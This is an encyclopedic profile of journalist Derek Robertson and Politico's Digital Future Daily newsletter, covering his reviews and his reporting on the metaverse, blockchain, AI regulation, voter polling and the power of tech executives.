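# Derek Robertson, technology journalist and writer of Politico's Digital Future Daily

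## Robertson's career before, during and after the newsletter

Derek Robertson is an American journalist who writes about technology, politics and popular culture. In April 2022 he took charge of Digital Future Daily, a new Politico newsletter on emerging technology and politics. Before that, he edited the digital side of a city magazine in Indianapolis, taught at a university there and wrote for several national publications. More recently he has reviewed books, films and television.

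Politico, founded in 2007, covers politics and policy from Washington, New York, Brussels and a growing number of American state capitals. Sydney Business Insights' *Politico*, a profile that is promotional in tone, names two kinds of reader: people with a professional interest in public affairs, and people who enjoy politics as a sport. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *Politico’s Final Print Edition* (2025), the company printed a newspaper twice a week while Congress was in session and sent it to the offices of most elected officials in Washington. It stopped printing on 18 December 2025 and now publishes only online. The German publisher Axel Springer owns Politico. In January 2026, after what Korach (2026), in *POLITICO’s Messy Playbook*, called "a bruising year of staff cuts", co-founder and editor-in-chief John Harris told staff that he would step back from daily oversight of the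 newsroom and that the search for a new top editor was starting. Robertson has also contributed to Politico Magazine, which publishes the company's longer features and essays.

### Indianapolis, freelance work and a first spell at Politico

The fullest outline of Robertson's early career is SXSW's *Derek Robertson*, a short speaker biography for a session on 10 March 2024 at South by Southwest, the technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. The festival says participants supply its programme descriptions, so the biography is probably close to Robertson's own account. It gives no dates, and the order of his jobs is unclear.

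Robertson was digital editor of Indianapolis Monthly and taught at Indiana University-Purdue University Indianapolis, a campus the two universities ran jointly. He also wrote for The Atlantic, for The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine of politics and books, and for The Ringer, a website about sport and pop culture. None of these is a technology publication, though he later covered technology.

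In *Why Biden's base is in distress*, an edition of Politico's morning newsletter Playbook, Lizza and Daniels (2022) announced the launch of Digital Future Daily on 5 April and wrote that Robertson was "returning to POLITICO to lead the newsletter". The word "returning" is the only evidence that he had worked at Politico before 2022. Lizza and Daniels did not say what his earlier job was or when he held it.

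### At Digital Future Daily

Robertson led the newsletter from the start but always shared it. In the same notice, Lizza and Daniels gave his colleague Ben Schreckinger two days a week to cover cryptocurrency. By early 2024, descriptions of Robertson no longer used the word "lead". The festival biography calls him "a reporter" for Digital Future Daily, and an author note from the month before calls him its co-author. His duties may have changed in those two years, but it is just as likely that nobody chose the words carefully, since both texts were for outsiders who only needed to know where he worked.

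SXSW described Robertson's beat as "the intersection of emerging technology, politics, and Silicon Valley culture". He was still covering it in the summer of 2024. The Benton Institute, an American foundation concerned with communications policy, has a page of summaries titled *Derek Robertson*. It includes a piece on the presidential race, written when Kamala Harris had all but secured the Democratic nomination, in which Robertson treated the contest as a choice between two visions of the future, both with roots in California.

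Robertson also wrote about culture outside Politico. On 8 February 2024 the Washington Examiner, a conservative magazine and news site, published his essay *What you learn revisiting MTV’s mean-spirited ’00s dating shows*. His name is a common one, but the author note at the end mentions both Digital Future Daily and Politico Magazine, which confirms that this is the same Derek Robertson.

The essay is about the television programmes of the early and mid-2000s in which young Americans competed for dates. Robertson calls them "training grounds for the modern mind", and he seems to mean fairly literally that people learned from them to behave as though a camera were always running. In *Singled Out*, from the 1990s, one judge narrowed down fifty unseen suitors while two sarcastic hosts kept the tone joking. The programmes that followed had no hosts. *DisMissed*, from 2001, sent one person out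 with two rivals at once, and in the episode Robertson describes, a contestant plays the seductress so badly that the others cringe. *Next* paid each suitor a dollar for every minute before rejection, often less than a subway fare in total. Robertson thinks the nastiest was the later *Parental Control*, in which parents who disliked their child's boyfriend or girlfriend auditioned replacements.

Robertson needs this sequence to answer Mark Greif, a co-founder of the literary magazine n+1. Greif argued in 2005 that people on reality television try to play someone else but are too ordinary and polite to manage it, so the imitation comes out odd and individual. Robertson allows that this may have been true then, but argues that it no longer held by the time of *Parental Control*, because the contestants had learned their roles from a decade of these shows.

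Robertson's best evidence about *Parental Control* seems to conflict with his larger claim, and he doesn't address this. A former contestant wrote that the producers had supplied nearly everything the parents and the boyfriend said. That suggests heavier coaching at the end of the period, whereas Robertson claims that young people came to need less of it. Both could be true if viewers at home had learned what the people on screen were reciting, but he would have to make that argument.

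Robertson concludes by contrasting the crude, openly lustful contestants with young people today, who he believes have less sex and spend their time looking at screens instead. In his view, they still perform but have lost the purpose the performance once served. His reading of the programmes is sharp, and he had plainly watched many episodes, but his claim about how a generation lives is a hunch for which he offers no figures.

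### The reviews since 2025

It is unclear when Robertson left Politico and what staff post, if any, he took next. The best clue is his author note for the Washington Examiner's *The return of the 'King of the Hill'*, a television review from 14 August 2025, which reads only "Derek Robertson is a writer in Brooklyn". Eighteen months earlier, the same magazine had listed both of his Politico affiliations. He had probably left by August 2025, though an author note is weak evidence of that.

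He also wrote for the Washington Examiner. Its archive of his articles, *Derek Robertson*, runs to four pages, and the first lists ten pieces published between 8 August 2025 and 20 February 2026. All but one are about films, television or books, and the other is about why government advice about alcohol never makes sense.

Robertson argues in his own voice in these pieces, and in several of them he complains that American culture has got worse and that the usual explanations are incomplete. He makes this complaint most mildly in his review of the *King of the Hill* revival. Mike Judge's original cartoon, which ran from 1997 to 2009, followed Hank Hill, a buttoned-up Texan who sells propane. In the 2025 revival, Hank comes home after years of work in Saudi Arabia. Robertson writes that between the two series, social media made people antisocial, educational standards fell, and the Great Recession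 left inequality to fester.

Robertson picks out a scene at the George W. Bush Presidential Center in Dallas, where Hank's neighbour Dale, a conspiracy theorist, tells a tour group that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies at the centre of the 2008 crash, were one person. Hank objects that they were institutions, but the tourists side with Dale. Robertson observes that Dale, the local crank in 1997, is now the ordinary man. He admires how the quarrel ends when everybody goes off to dinner. He thinks most of life happens among relatives, neighbours and used-car dealers, outside what he calls "the thunderdome of the attention economy", and that Judge is right to show political division as something people can set aside.

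Two months later, he was less relaxed about division. *Has Thomas Pynchon still got it?*, in the Washington Examiner, reviews *Shadow Ticket*, a novel in which a Milwaukee detective in 1932 goes looking for a cheese heiress and ends up among fascist gangs in Budapest. Other critics had called the book minor because it leans on slapstick and resolves nothing. Robertson replies that Pynchon has worked this way for sixty years, and he calls the novel a masterpiece. He reads it as a study of how decent people let violence happen. The thugs hardly care whether the man they seize really is a Jew, because they want the violence itself, and they get away with it because everyone else has grown lazy and cynical. Robertson supports this reading with good evidence from outside the novel, a 1993 essay in which Pynchon described sloth as a political failing and the rise of fascism between the wars as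 its finest hour.

Robertson complains most strongly about decline in *The first draft of cultural history*, published in the Washington Examiner on 9 January 2026. It reviews *Blank Space*, in which the culture writer W. David Marx surveys the last twenty-five years and concludes that commerce and politics have pushed out artistic invention. Robertson thinks an honest reader could hardly disagree, and he briefly criticizes those who see "AI-generated slop" as the next step in the tradition of the Psalms. He also shares Marx's dislike of poptimism, the doctrine, current among critics from the mid-2000s, that chart pop deserves as much scrutiny and respect as music made for art's sake. Marx argues that poptimism lowered standards. Robertson also complains that under it, anyone who mocked certain singers risked being taken for a misogynist or a racist.

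Marx and Robertson disagree about politics. Marx argues that an empty mainstream let the right pose as the counterculture. Robertson accepts that the right now holds that position, but he puts much of the blame on progressives who policed everyone else's opinions, and he points out that Marx's programme for recovery begins with a call to "rebuild and enforce social norms". If Robertson is right about the cause, that remedy would make things worse, but he asserts the cause more than he argues for it. The review offers no evidence from audiences or voters that people turned to Joe Rogan because progressives had hectored them, rather than simply because they found him more entertaining.

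Some of his other objections don't depend on a theory of politics. Marx sits on the board of a Japanese streetwear brand and praises its founder at length without mentioning the connection. The book covers so much that the Arab Spring gets only a few paragraphs. Robertson's strongest objection is that Marx argues for artistic standards in a book that "has absolutely no style", so he thinks only people who already agree will finish it.

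The Washington Examiner's *Coppola, Lucas, Spielberg, and why Hollywood doesn’t make ‘em like they used to* (2026), the latest of the ten, again centres on technology and is the closest to his old beat. It opens with the failed prediction that cheap cameras, editing software and the internet would free film-makers from the studios. George Lucas believed something similar in 1996, when he told Forbes that whoever controls the means of production controls the creative vision.

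The book under review, Paul Fischer's *The Last Kings of Hollywood*, is about how this hope went wrong. Francis Ford Coppola founded a company, American Zoetrope, so that directors could work without interference, and its first film, Lucas's *THX 1138*, failed with the studio and the public alike. Lucas and Steven Spielberg then did well out of adventure stories in the style of the comic books and serials they had loved as boys. Executives such as Barry Diller at Paramount were looking for exactly that, films with a simple premise that could run to sequels. As Robertson draws out the argument, Coppola and Lucas both wanted to make the films they liked on their own terms, and what Lucas liked happened to be what the studios were learning to sell. (He makes two slips along the way: Coppola studied film at UCLA, not the University of Southern California, and *THX 1138* came out in 1971, not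 1981.)

Robertson then turns to *Iron Lung*, a video-game adaptation that the YouTube star Markiplier paid for, wrote, directed, edited and acted in. He made it without studio interference, and it became the surprise hit of early 2026. The film is very nearly what Lucas had dreamed of, but Robertson quotes two reviewers who found it tedious. He argues that technology and money determine who gets to make a film, but that its fate depends on the public's taste, which is now scarce. One dull hit can't establish that, and the 1970s had dull hits too. It is evidence, though, against the older prediction, which assumed that only the studios kept audiences from getting better films.

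## The newsletter's format and its coverage of the metaverse and blockchain

Lizza and Daniels announced Digital Future Daily in an issue of Playbook that also carried an advertisement for it. According to the advertisement, the newsletter would explain "how the next wave of tech will reshape civic and political life", with activism, fundraising, lobbying and legislating as examples. The advertisement also described it as a re-imagined version of Politico's morning technology letter, though the new one came out in the afternoon.

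Stephen Heuser, then the editor of Politico Magazine, designed the newsletter. In a staff memo that Talking Biz News published, Politico's global managing editor, Sudeep Reddy, called Heuser the newsletter's "architect" and announced his promotion to the new post of global technology editor. Reddy wrote that the newsletter had already broadened Politico's coverage of power and new industries, but he gave no readership figures.

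Many old editions of the newsletter survive only as copies of the email on private blogs, some without a byline. Because Ben Schreckinger covered cryptocurrency two days a week, an unsigned crypto edition from 2022 is more likely to be his than Robertson's.

### One edition, taken apart

Robertson's *A promise to remake the web with blockchain* (2024), the 10 April edition, opens with an essay of roughly 900 words on a book by the venture capitalist Chris Dixon, whom Robertson had interviewed. Three shorter items on AI follow. One relays advice to Congress that the AI critic Gary Marcus published in Politico Magazine. Another summarizes a study by the AI company Anthropic of how persuasive its models are, and the last condenses a report by Robertson's colleague Gian Volpicelli on European chatbots built for local languages. The edition ends with a joke from Twitter, a set of links and the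 team's email addresses.

Robertson took all three short items from other people's published work and added almost no opinion, so his views appear mainly in the essay.

Robertson was first of the six people on the team list, followed by Mohar Chatterjee, who also wrote editions, then Heuser, Nate Robson, Daniella Cheslow and Christine Mui. Schreckinger, who had headed the list in May 2023, was no longer on it, though the footer still included an invitation to follow Schreckinger on Twitter.

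Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsored the edition. Its advertisements described surgeons practising cataract operations in virtual reality and invited readers to "explore the impact of the metaverse". Other sponsors also had business in Washington. In May 2023 the wireless industry's trade association used its advertisements to ask Congress for more radio spectrum. Meta was an awkward sponsor because the newsletter wrote about it constantly. Robertson's essay in this edition still set out at length Dixon's case for cutting out middlemen like Facebook.

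### The Future in Five Questions

On Fridays an interview replaced the essay. The questionnaire hardly changed from week to week:

- What is one underrated big idea?
- What technology is overhyped?
- What book most shaped your conception of the future?
- What could government be doing about technology that it isn't?
- What has surprised you most this year?

Robertson conducted many of these interviews. In *5 questions for Meta's Erin Egan and Michel Protti* (2023) he interviewed Meta's two chief privacy officers, the first time the feature had two guests, and for *5 questions for XRA's Liz Hyman* (2024) he reported from Las Vegas on the head of the virtual-reality industry's trade group. Other writers also conducted interviews for the feature. Chatterjee (2023) interviewed the head of a company that sells AI to banks in *5 questions for Silent Eight's Martin Markiewicz*, to which Robertson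 contributed only a short signed item on Meta's data centres. Politico's *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar*, apparently from 2025, names the interviewer only as "Steven", probably Steven Overly, whom Meridian lists as host of Politico's technology podcast. At the end of 2024 the newsletter collected some of its guests' answers in *The year in 5 questions* (2024).

A fixed list of questions makes it easy to compare guests, but it also gives them an easy chance to advertise. Markiewicz's underrated idea was making AI safe for work where mistakes are expensive, such as checking bank customers against sanctions lists, which is what his company does. The published versions of that interview and Robertson's interview with Dixon contain no follow-up questions.

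### Whether it still appears

Digital Future Daily is probably no longer published, though no announcement of its closure has surfaced. Heuser left Politico in a restructuring, according to a March notice, *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures* (Roush, 2026). Six months later the company announced Decoded, a technology-policy venture that draws on nearly 50 journalists, with a daily newsletter from 5 October. *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative* (Roush, 2026) named its writers as Brendan Bordelon, Calder McHugh, Christine Mui and Sam Sutton.

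Decoded was running by December, when Roush (2026) reported in *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter* that it was already previewing a legal offshoot, with Nate Robson as editor. Mui and Robson had both been on the Digital Future Daily team in 2024. Decoded has most likely replaced Digital Future Daily, since a company has little reason to run two daily newsletters on the same subject, though Roush's notices on Decoded don't mention the older one. Robertson is not among Decoded's writers.

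### The metaverse

The metaverse is a set of shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets or ordinary screens, where each person appears as a figure called an avatar. The word has always been used loosely. Policy Horizons Canada's *Metaverses* (2024), a Canadian government paper, lists the essential features as three dimensions and a high degree of interactivity, openness, compatibility and persistence. It also says there may never be a single metaverse, only several, each controlled by a company, a community or a state.

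Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. As Dugan (2021) reported in Fortune, the company expected to spend years and billions of dollars on what Mark Zuckerberg called the "embodied Internet". Digital Future Daily began less than six months later, when the metaverse had attracted a great deal of money but there were few virtual places to visit.

In one of his first editions, *Crimefighting in the metaverse* (13 April 2022), Robertson argued that harassment was a more urgent problem than theft or virtual black markets. He cited a Morning Consult poll in which 70 percent of respondents called virtual abuse a problem, though that figure includes those who thought it a minor one. The poll also found that abuse and the misuse of personal data worried potential users most.

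Robertson doubted that the law would be ready. He pointed out that legislators had taken years to deal with cyberstalking and revenge porn, and that authorities had arrested suspects over a huge bitcoin theft for laundering the money, not for stealing it. The edition's bolder ideas came from other people. Joan O'Hara of the XR Association, the trade group that Hyman runs, wondered where the law should draw the line between physical and virtual contact when virtual contact "feels so real". Pin Lean Lau, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, raised the possibility of legal personhood for avatars. Will Duffield, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, said that the question with any new technology is what "the first politically salient incident" will be. Robertson similarly suggested that nobody might understand the metaverse's legal quirks until some unlucky user's case set a precedent.

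Robertson (2022) was more cheerful a week later in *Politics in the metaverse*. He started from an experiment by Emily Baker-White of BuzzFeed News, who had built a private space in Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual-world platform, and filled it with conspiracy theories that Facebook would have banned. Moderators did nothing for a day and a half. After a colleague of Baker-White's reported the space, a moderator eventually decided that it broke no rules. Meta removed it only after BuzzFeed contacted the company's press office.

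Robertson found a reason for hope in this, though most people would call it a failure of moderation. Only four reporters ever saw the place. He reasoned that information might travel more slowly and reach fewer people in a world that imitates the physical one, because no central feed pushes it at everyone at once. Most of the explanation came from Duffield, who said that an avatar can't easily address a crowd, that speech is "local and ephemeral", and that gestures or catchphrases would spread more readily than anything with an author's name on it.

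The experiment doesn't support this. The space had only four visitors because Baker-White kept it private, and posts in a private Facebook group with four members would have spread no further. Robertson also cites right-wing apps such as Parler and Truth Social, and French president Emmanuel Macron's campaign headquarters in the game Minecraft, as early forms of closed-off spaces where like-minded people gather. These are odd examples because he began by complaining about polarization, and it isn't obvious that grouping people with their own side would reduce it. He did hedge, writing of politics moving to the metaverse "when (or if)" it happened, calling the discussion mostly speculative, and expecting new problems that the internet's existing rules wouldn't solve.

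His points about money were better supported. Meta had just said that it would take up to 47.5 percent of what creators earned from selling virtual goods, after Zuckerberg had publicly attacked Apple for taking 30 percent. Robertson explained that Meta would take 30 percent for the use of its headset platform and another 17.5 percent for selling inside Horizon Worlds, which leaves the maker of a $100 item with $52.50. He thought Meta looked more like the government of a new country, taxing every dollar, than a shopping-mall landlord, and he expected more fights over such fees. He ended the edition by describing a revival of Habitat, a 1986 online world where, he noted, people could already do almost everything they could do in Horizon Worlds.

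By June 2023 the questions in the newsletter had become harder, though it isn't certain that Robertson was asking them, because the surviving copy has no byline. Digital Future Daily had an exclusive on a report by Meta and The Economist's research arm. The report adapted an index of internet access to measure how ready countries were for the metaverse, assessing availability, affordability, relevance and readiness. Kevin Chan, a policy director at Meta, thought relevance was the hardest, meaning that people need a reason to go there. His examples were warehouse operators testing changes on a virtual copy of the building and surgeons exploring an operation beforehand. The interviewer pointed out that the technology wasn't yet widely used even in rich Western countries, and was surprised at how little the report mentioned China. Chan answered the China question by saying he wanted open standards,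 without mentioning the country. He also said that existing law already covered much of what happens in the metaverse, the opposite of what Robertson had suggested in 2022.

Robertson then lowered his expectations. In December, Robertson (2023) conceded in *Metaverse classes are in session* that a comprehensive metaverse "might be a long way off". He was writing about something smaller, Meta's partnerships with college teachers, and met the company's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, in a virtual room. The following month, Digital Future Daily's *Apple's big incremental metaverse leap* (2024) covered Apple's new headset, the Vision Pro. Robertson probably wrote it, since it quotes a conversation with Hyman at the Las Vegas trade show. Hyman admitted the price was "probably not for consumer uptake" but hoped the device would encourage developers to make more for people to do. In March,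 Politico's *The metaverse wars heat up* (2024) described adoption as still "stubbornly low".

Virtual worlds have since lost the prominence at Politico that they had in the newsletter's first month. When the company launched Decoded in September 2026, its global editor-in-chief, Jonathan Greenberger, described "technologies more powerful than anything humanity has ever experienced" in a statement that Roush quoted. The announcement contains nothing about virtual worlds, which shows Politico's change in focus but is weak evidence about the headsets themselves.

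### Blockchain

A blockchain is a digital ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single company or bank controls it. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin run on blockchains, as do NFTs, which are tokens that record who owns a digital item. Robertson had already warned in *Crimefighting in the metaverse* that thieves found NFTs easy to steal.

Robertson covers the subject most fully in his April 2024 essay on Dixon, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in blockchain companies. Dixon's book *Read Write Own* came out that January, a little over a year after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Dixon responds to the scandals by separating speculation in tokens, which he calls the "casino," from the underlying software, which he calls the "computer" and which lets strangers verify things without a central authority. He thinks the casino draws so much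 attention that people overlook the computer.

Dixon's case for the computer starts with ownership. People who register a web address own it, unlike a Facebook account, and can publish there without fear that a platform will bury the page. Dixon wants people to own their whole digital presence in the same way, connecting through a blockchain and the apps built on it. Such a network needs developers and early users, so its founders issue tokens to reward people who join early, build tools or follow the rules. Dixon calls this "tokenomics" and thinks it gives blockchain projects an advantage over non-profit ones, which can't raise enough money. He told Robertson that social networks took in $150 billion the previous year, and that if the intermediaries kept 10 percent instead of all of it, $130 billion would go to the participants. (Nine-tenths would be $135 billion.) His calculation leaves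 out the cost of running a social network and assumes that advertisers would stay.

Robertson found the case "pretty compelling" at a time when most people in digital media struggle to make a living. He was skeptical of tokenomics, writing that "my critical radar began to ping furiously". If the computer camp relies on financial rewards to produce good behavior, he reasoned, it has more in common with the casino camp than either would like to admit. People have long argued over whether well-designed incentives produce good markets, and he saw no reason why software should settle the question. Dixon answered that computer people think long-term and casino people short-term, and that good conduct can be written into the code, so that Google's old motto "don't be evil" becomes "can't be evil".

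Robertson expected a great deal of power to pass from the big platforms to users if Dixon got his way, but he doubted that users would behave any better with it. He thought they would bargain for advantage as the previous generation had, and that only "supremely intelligent" code could prevent another round of monopoly. This is a good objection, and it doesn't depend on FTX or any other fraud.

Two days later, Robertson's *5 questions for Chris Dixon* (2024) gave Dixon a chance to reply, but its standard questions didn't cover the objection and Dixon didn't address it. He called the productive use of blockchains underrated and the "casino" of token speculation overhyped. He also argued that Google can add AI to its products and keep its business model, whereas Facebook can't easily copy a social network in which the money never flows to the centre. His surprise of the year was how fast the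 market had recovered, with bitcoin at a record high about a month earlier. That was an unfortunate choice for someone who wanted readers to look past speculation, since speculators bet on token prices. Dixon gave no figures for how many people were using blockchains productively.

Dixon also complained that American regulators sued first and left the courts to spend five years working out the rules. He wanted Congress to legislate after a public debate. Without stating the connection, Robertson followed this in the same edition with an item from Politico's Massachusetts newsletter, which reported that cryptocurrency executives were giving money to a Republican who hoped to unseat Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's main opponents.

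Congress has since given Dixon some of the legislation the industry wanted. In 2025 Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, reported that President Trump had signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (cryptocurrencies whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar). But a law on payment tokens doesn't resolve Robertson's question of whether token rewards would make a social network fairer to its users.

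## Coverage of AI policy and the politics of Silicon Valley

### Why Washington was slow to regulate AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that he would welcome a new federal agency for AI. Two days later, in *The one big problem Washington faces on AI* (2023), Robertson argued that Congress was working on today's problems or even yesterday's. He wrote that lawmakers were applying the vocabulary of the social-media era to an entirely new technology. He drew partly on Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, who said people were "borrowing mental models from data privacy debates from five years ago".

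The experts he quoted disagreed about what to do instead. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation wanted existing regulators to handle AI in the industries they already knew. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wanted a new agency to enforce a "duty of care", which would require companies to identify and reduce the harm their products might do. Neil Chilson of Stand Together, whom Robertson grouped with the libertarians, couldn't see what problem a new agency would solve and worried about ceding ground to China.

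Robertson objected only to Wheeler's plan. He pointed out that a duty of care covers harm a company can foresee, and that AI developers can't always explain what goes on inside their systems. That difficulty is real, but it also weakens Chilson's position, because waiting for a tangible danger is risky if nobody can predict what the danger will be. In a later edition on Wheeler's book *Techlash*, which the Benton Institute summarizes, Robertson called Wheeler's approach "regulatory futurism".

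Congress had made no more progress by September. *Why AI is such a hard problem for DC* (2023) reports on Politico's AI & Tech Summit, held the day before. To Robertson, competition with China seemed the clear issue abroad, but he found the priorities at home "murkier". Representative Jay Obernolte, vice chair of the congressional AI caucus, was still asking whether to create an agency or strengthen the existing regulators, the question that had divided Wheeler and Omaar four months earlier. Senator Todd Young thought it "very likely" that the current Congress would pass at least some narrow rules, but he was vague about what they would be. Representative Ted Lieu said the fight over a government shutdown was getting in the way.

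Robertson concluded that Silicon Valley was "still in the driver's seat", at least for now. He based this on reporting by his colleague Daniella Cheslow that regulators were relying partly on the companies' goodwill. A vice-president of the chipmaker Qualcomm had told the summit that "quite a few of us have our own set of guardrails".

The following June, Robertson described Washington as "fumbling through" its proposals and dismissed the most sweeping of them as "more of a plan to have a plan". Nearly two years later, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) described a Congress with a history of getting stuck on privacy, social media and now AI, and also pointed to heavy lobbying and growing demands from constituents. Robertson's 2023 editions focused more on what lawmakers didn't yet understand, an explanation that becomes less convincing as they have more time to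 learn.

### What voters wanted

Robertson relied heavily on the AI Policy Institute for polls. It gave Digital Future Daily exclusive results in June and July 2024, and Politico (2024) had another exclusive from it that spring, on the use of public data to train AI. In its press release *New Poll*, the institute, an advocacy group, describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI" and wants regulation. It plans to use its polls to pressure lawmakers. The numbers may still be right, but the wording of the questions needs a close look because the mission presumes what the polls will find. Robertson called the institute "pro-regulation" in June. In July he dropped the label and misnamed the institute the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute".

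His first edition on the subject, *Poll: AI is looking more partisan*, dates from early 2024. In the opening lines, which the Benton Institute reproduces, Robertson says one of the nice things about covering new technology is that it is less partisan than most policy issues, then adds, "That might be changing." The poll was almost certainly the institute's 15 January survey of 1,021 voters, which had a margin of error of 5.1 points. The Blaze's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future* opens its account of that survey with nearly the same sentence.

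In the January poll, 76 percent preferred a candidate who would regulate AI "because the risks it poses are so large", and 24 percent preferred one who would keep the government's hands off because of the economic benefits. Those shares add up to 100, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. When the institute asked whether they trusted Joe Biden or Donald Trump more on AI, and did allow that answer, 36 percent weren't sure. The 76 percent figure probably overstates how many people had a firm opinion.

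There was little evidence of partisanship. Some 71 percent of Republicans also preferred the candidate who favored regulation. According to The Blaze, 66 percent of Democrats expected AI to benefit them personally, and Republicans were more skeptical about its effect on society. Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a presentation of the same survey, puts the figure for all voters at 54 percent.

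*Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk* (2024) covered an online poll about the legislative priorities proposed by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. The poll surveyed nearly 1,500 people in early June and had a margin of error of five points. More than half supported the plan and 11 percent opposed it, but over a third were still unsure after hearing what was in it. Robertson rightly emphasized this uncertainty, which is the "asterisk" in his title. Support for individual items ranged from 45 percent for research funding to nearly three-quarters for privacy protections. Republicans were consistently less supportive than Democrats, which Robertson attributed to the plan's coming from a Democratic leader under a Democratic president.

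The third poll, in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024), asked nearly 1,000 people to rate ideas from Trump and his allies. For a second Trump term, 29 percent chose rules "as strict as possible", 38 percent wanted to remove barriers but add safety regulations, only 4 percent wanted to remove all regulation, and 29 percent weren't sure. Even among Republicans, only 43 percent favored repealing Biden's executive order on AI. A third of Trump voters wanted to loosen rules on power generation to support AI, while 37 percent didn't.

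Robertson made too much of one survey result. Respondents preferred, by 15 points, keeping Americans safe from AI to keeping ahead of China. In what he called "a slightly different version of the question", they favored, by 43 points, keeping advanced AI from China, and he inferred that they now worried much more about China. But the second question no longer offered safety as the alternative. Respondents had to choose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech, so anyone worried about safety also had a reason to choose the more secure models.

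Later polls can help test his suggestion that AI was becoming partisan. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Bishop, 2025), published in November 2025, reported that the parties were about equally worried but differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans had been about 15 points more likely to be concerned (Tech Brew, 2025). The questions below differ too much to form a trend, but they show where the parties divide.

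| Date and position | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024: fund safety tests of advanced AI | nearly 75% | 38% | Robertson |
| June 2024: train workers for the AI economy | 73% | 41% | Robertson |
| June 2024: monitor AI to keep dangerous systems from adversaries | 84% | 72% | Robertson |
| July 2024: put protecting Americans from AI ahead of beating China (Biden and Trump voters) | 48% | 48% | Robertson |
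| July 2024: regulate as strictly as possible (Biden and Trump voters) | 30% | 31% | Robertson |
| 2025: more concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Tech Brew |

The two widest gaps concern items in Schumer's plan, which fits Robertson's explanation that Republicans were reacting to the sponsor. In Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), about three in four Trump voters still wanted strict regulation or at least broad principles, and only 13 percent thought the government should stay out. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* used Ipsos data from early 2026 and found that AI had so far not become a partisan issue.

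Republicans and Democrats now differ over AI companies, though, in the opposite direction from their split in January 2024. Axios (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris reputation survey, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Democrats, whom Robertson had described as the relative techno-optimists, are now the more skeptical party. He was right that the politics might change, but how each party feels about AI seems to depend a good deal on who is in the White House.

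### The power of a few technology leaders

Robertson's most sustained argument in his own voice is about the people who run technology companies. He made it in *Altman, Musk, and concentrated power in tech* (2023), which the Benton Institute lists as *Why Altman and Musk pose a problem for Washington*. The article came out in November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and while he was still out of the job. Schreckinger's *Washington watches as West Coast nerds fight for future of AI* (2023), published the day before, was also about the extraordinary power of start-up culture over strategically vital technology.

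Robertson wrote that big organizations move slowly and respond to rules, whereas "startup titans" do neither. He found it hard to imagine IBM or Microsoft changing its business on a leader's whim, as Elon Musk had done with free speech at Twitter (now X), Mark Zuckerberg with the metaverse and Altman with superintelligence. The same few people also kept turning up in one another's companies. Musk had co-founded OpenAI with Altman, and its interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, came from Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman once led. Hammond described OpenAI's staff culture to him as "cultish and borderline messianic". Robertson concluded that a very small group had "total, personalized control" over many of the systems shaping society, and that neither European regulation nor American antitrust enforcement had yet limited that control.

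"Total" was already too strong, because OpenAI's board had just fired Altman, one of Robertson's two main examples. Altman got his job back with help from Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. As Robertson recounted in *The year of the bosses* (2023), Microsoft backed Altman at once and offered him a place until he returned, while hundreds of employees protested. Robertson had used Microsoft as one of his two models of corporate slowness, yet it acted within days. Musk's failure to get directors who would "stand up to Sam" also fits badly with Robertson's claim, in the same edition, that the individuals with the most money "usually get exactly their way".

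Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and one of the newsletter's guests, had a better account of the episode. In the 2023 selection of *The year in 5 questions*, published the next day, she said that the companies providing the infrastructure "have the control". Zuckerberg is also an awkward example, since Meta was by then as much an established giant as a start-up. Robertson's contrast between old and new firms obscures the personal grip that Zuckerberg and Musk both had on their companies.

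In *The year of the bosses*, Robertson qualified his argument by observing that individuals matter in government as well. He named Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had made trouble for several large companies. Musk's fight with a Brazilian judge, the subject of a 2024 edition, later showed that at least one tech boss would respond to a rule once a court enforced it. Brazil blocked X that August and restored it in October, after the company had paid its fines.

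In *It's Trump's 'technopoly' now* (June 2024), Robertson extended the argument to electoral politics. He found it odd that Trump had become the candidate of crypto-loving Silicon Valley after calling cryptocurrency "based on thin air" and trying to ban TikTok. Robertson thought Trump's temperament mattered more than his policies. He called Trump the "disruptor-in-chief", who embodied the old start-up motto "move fast and break things". He compared this outlook with the Italian Futurists' love of danger and with a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named decaying institutions as the enemy.

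The critic Neil Postman introduced the word "technopoly" in 1992. Robertson summarized it as government by technology developers, for their own aims, with the consent of a public that has absorbed their values. Robertson thought Silicon Valley had put those values of renewal and breaking things at the center of American civic life, and that the Chinese threat, however real, was "a convenient political justification".

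The part about investors is persuasive. Robertson's own next poll, from five weeks later, weakens the part about the public, because just 3 percent of Trump's voters wanted to remove all regulation of AI. Young people drifting toward Trump may have wanted some kind of change, but Robertson offered no evidence that they wanted the same change as Andreessen.

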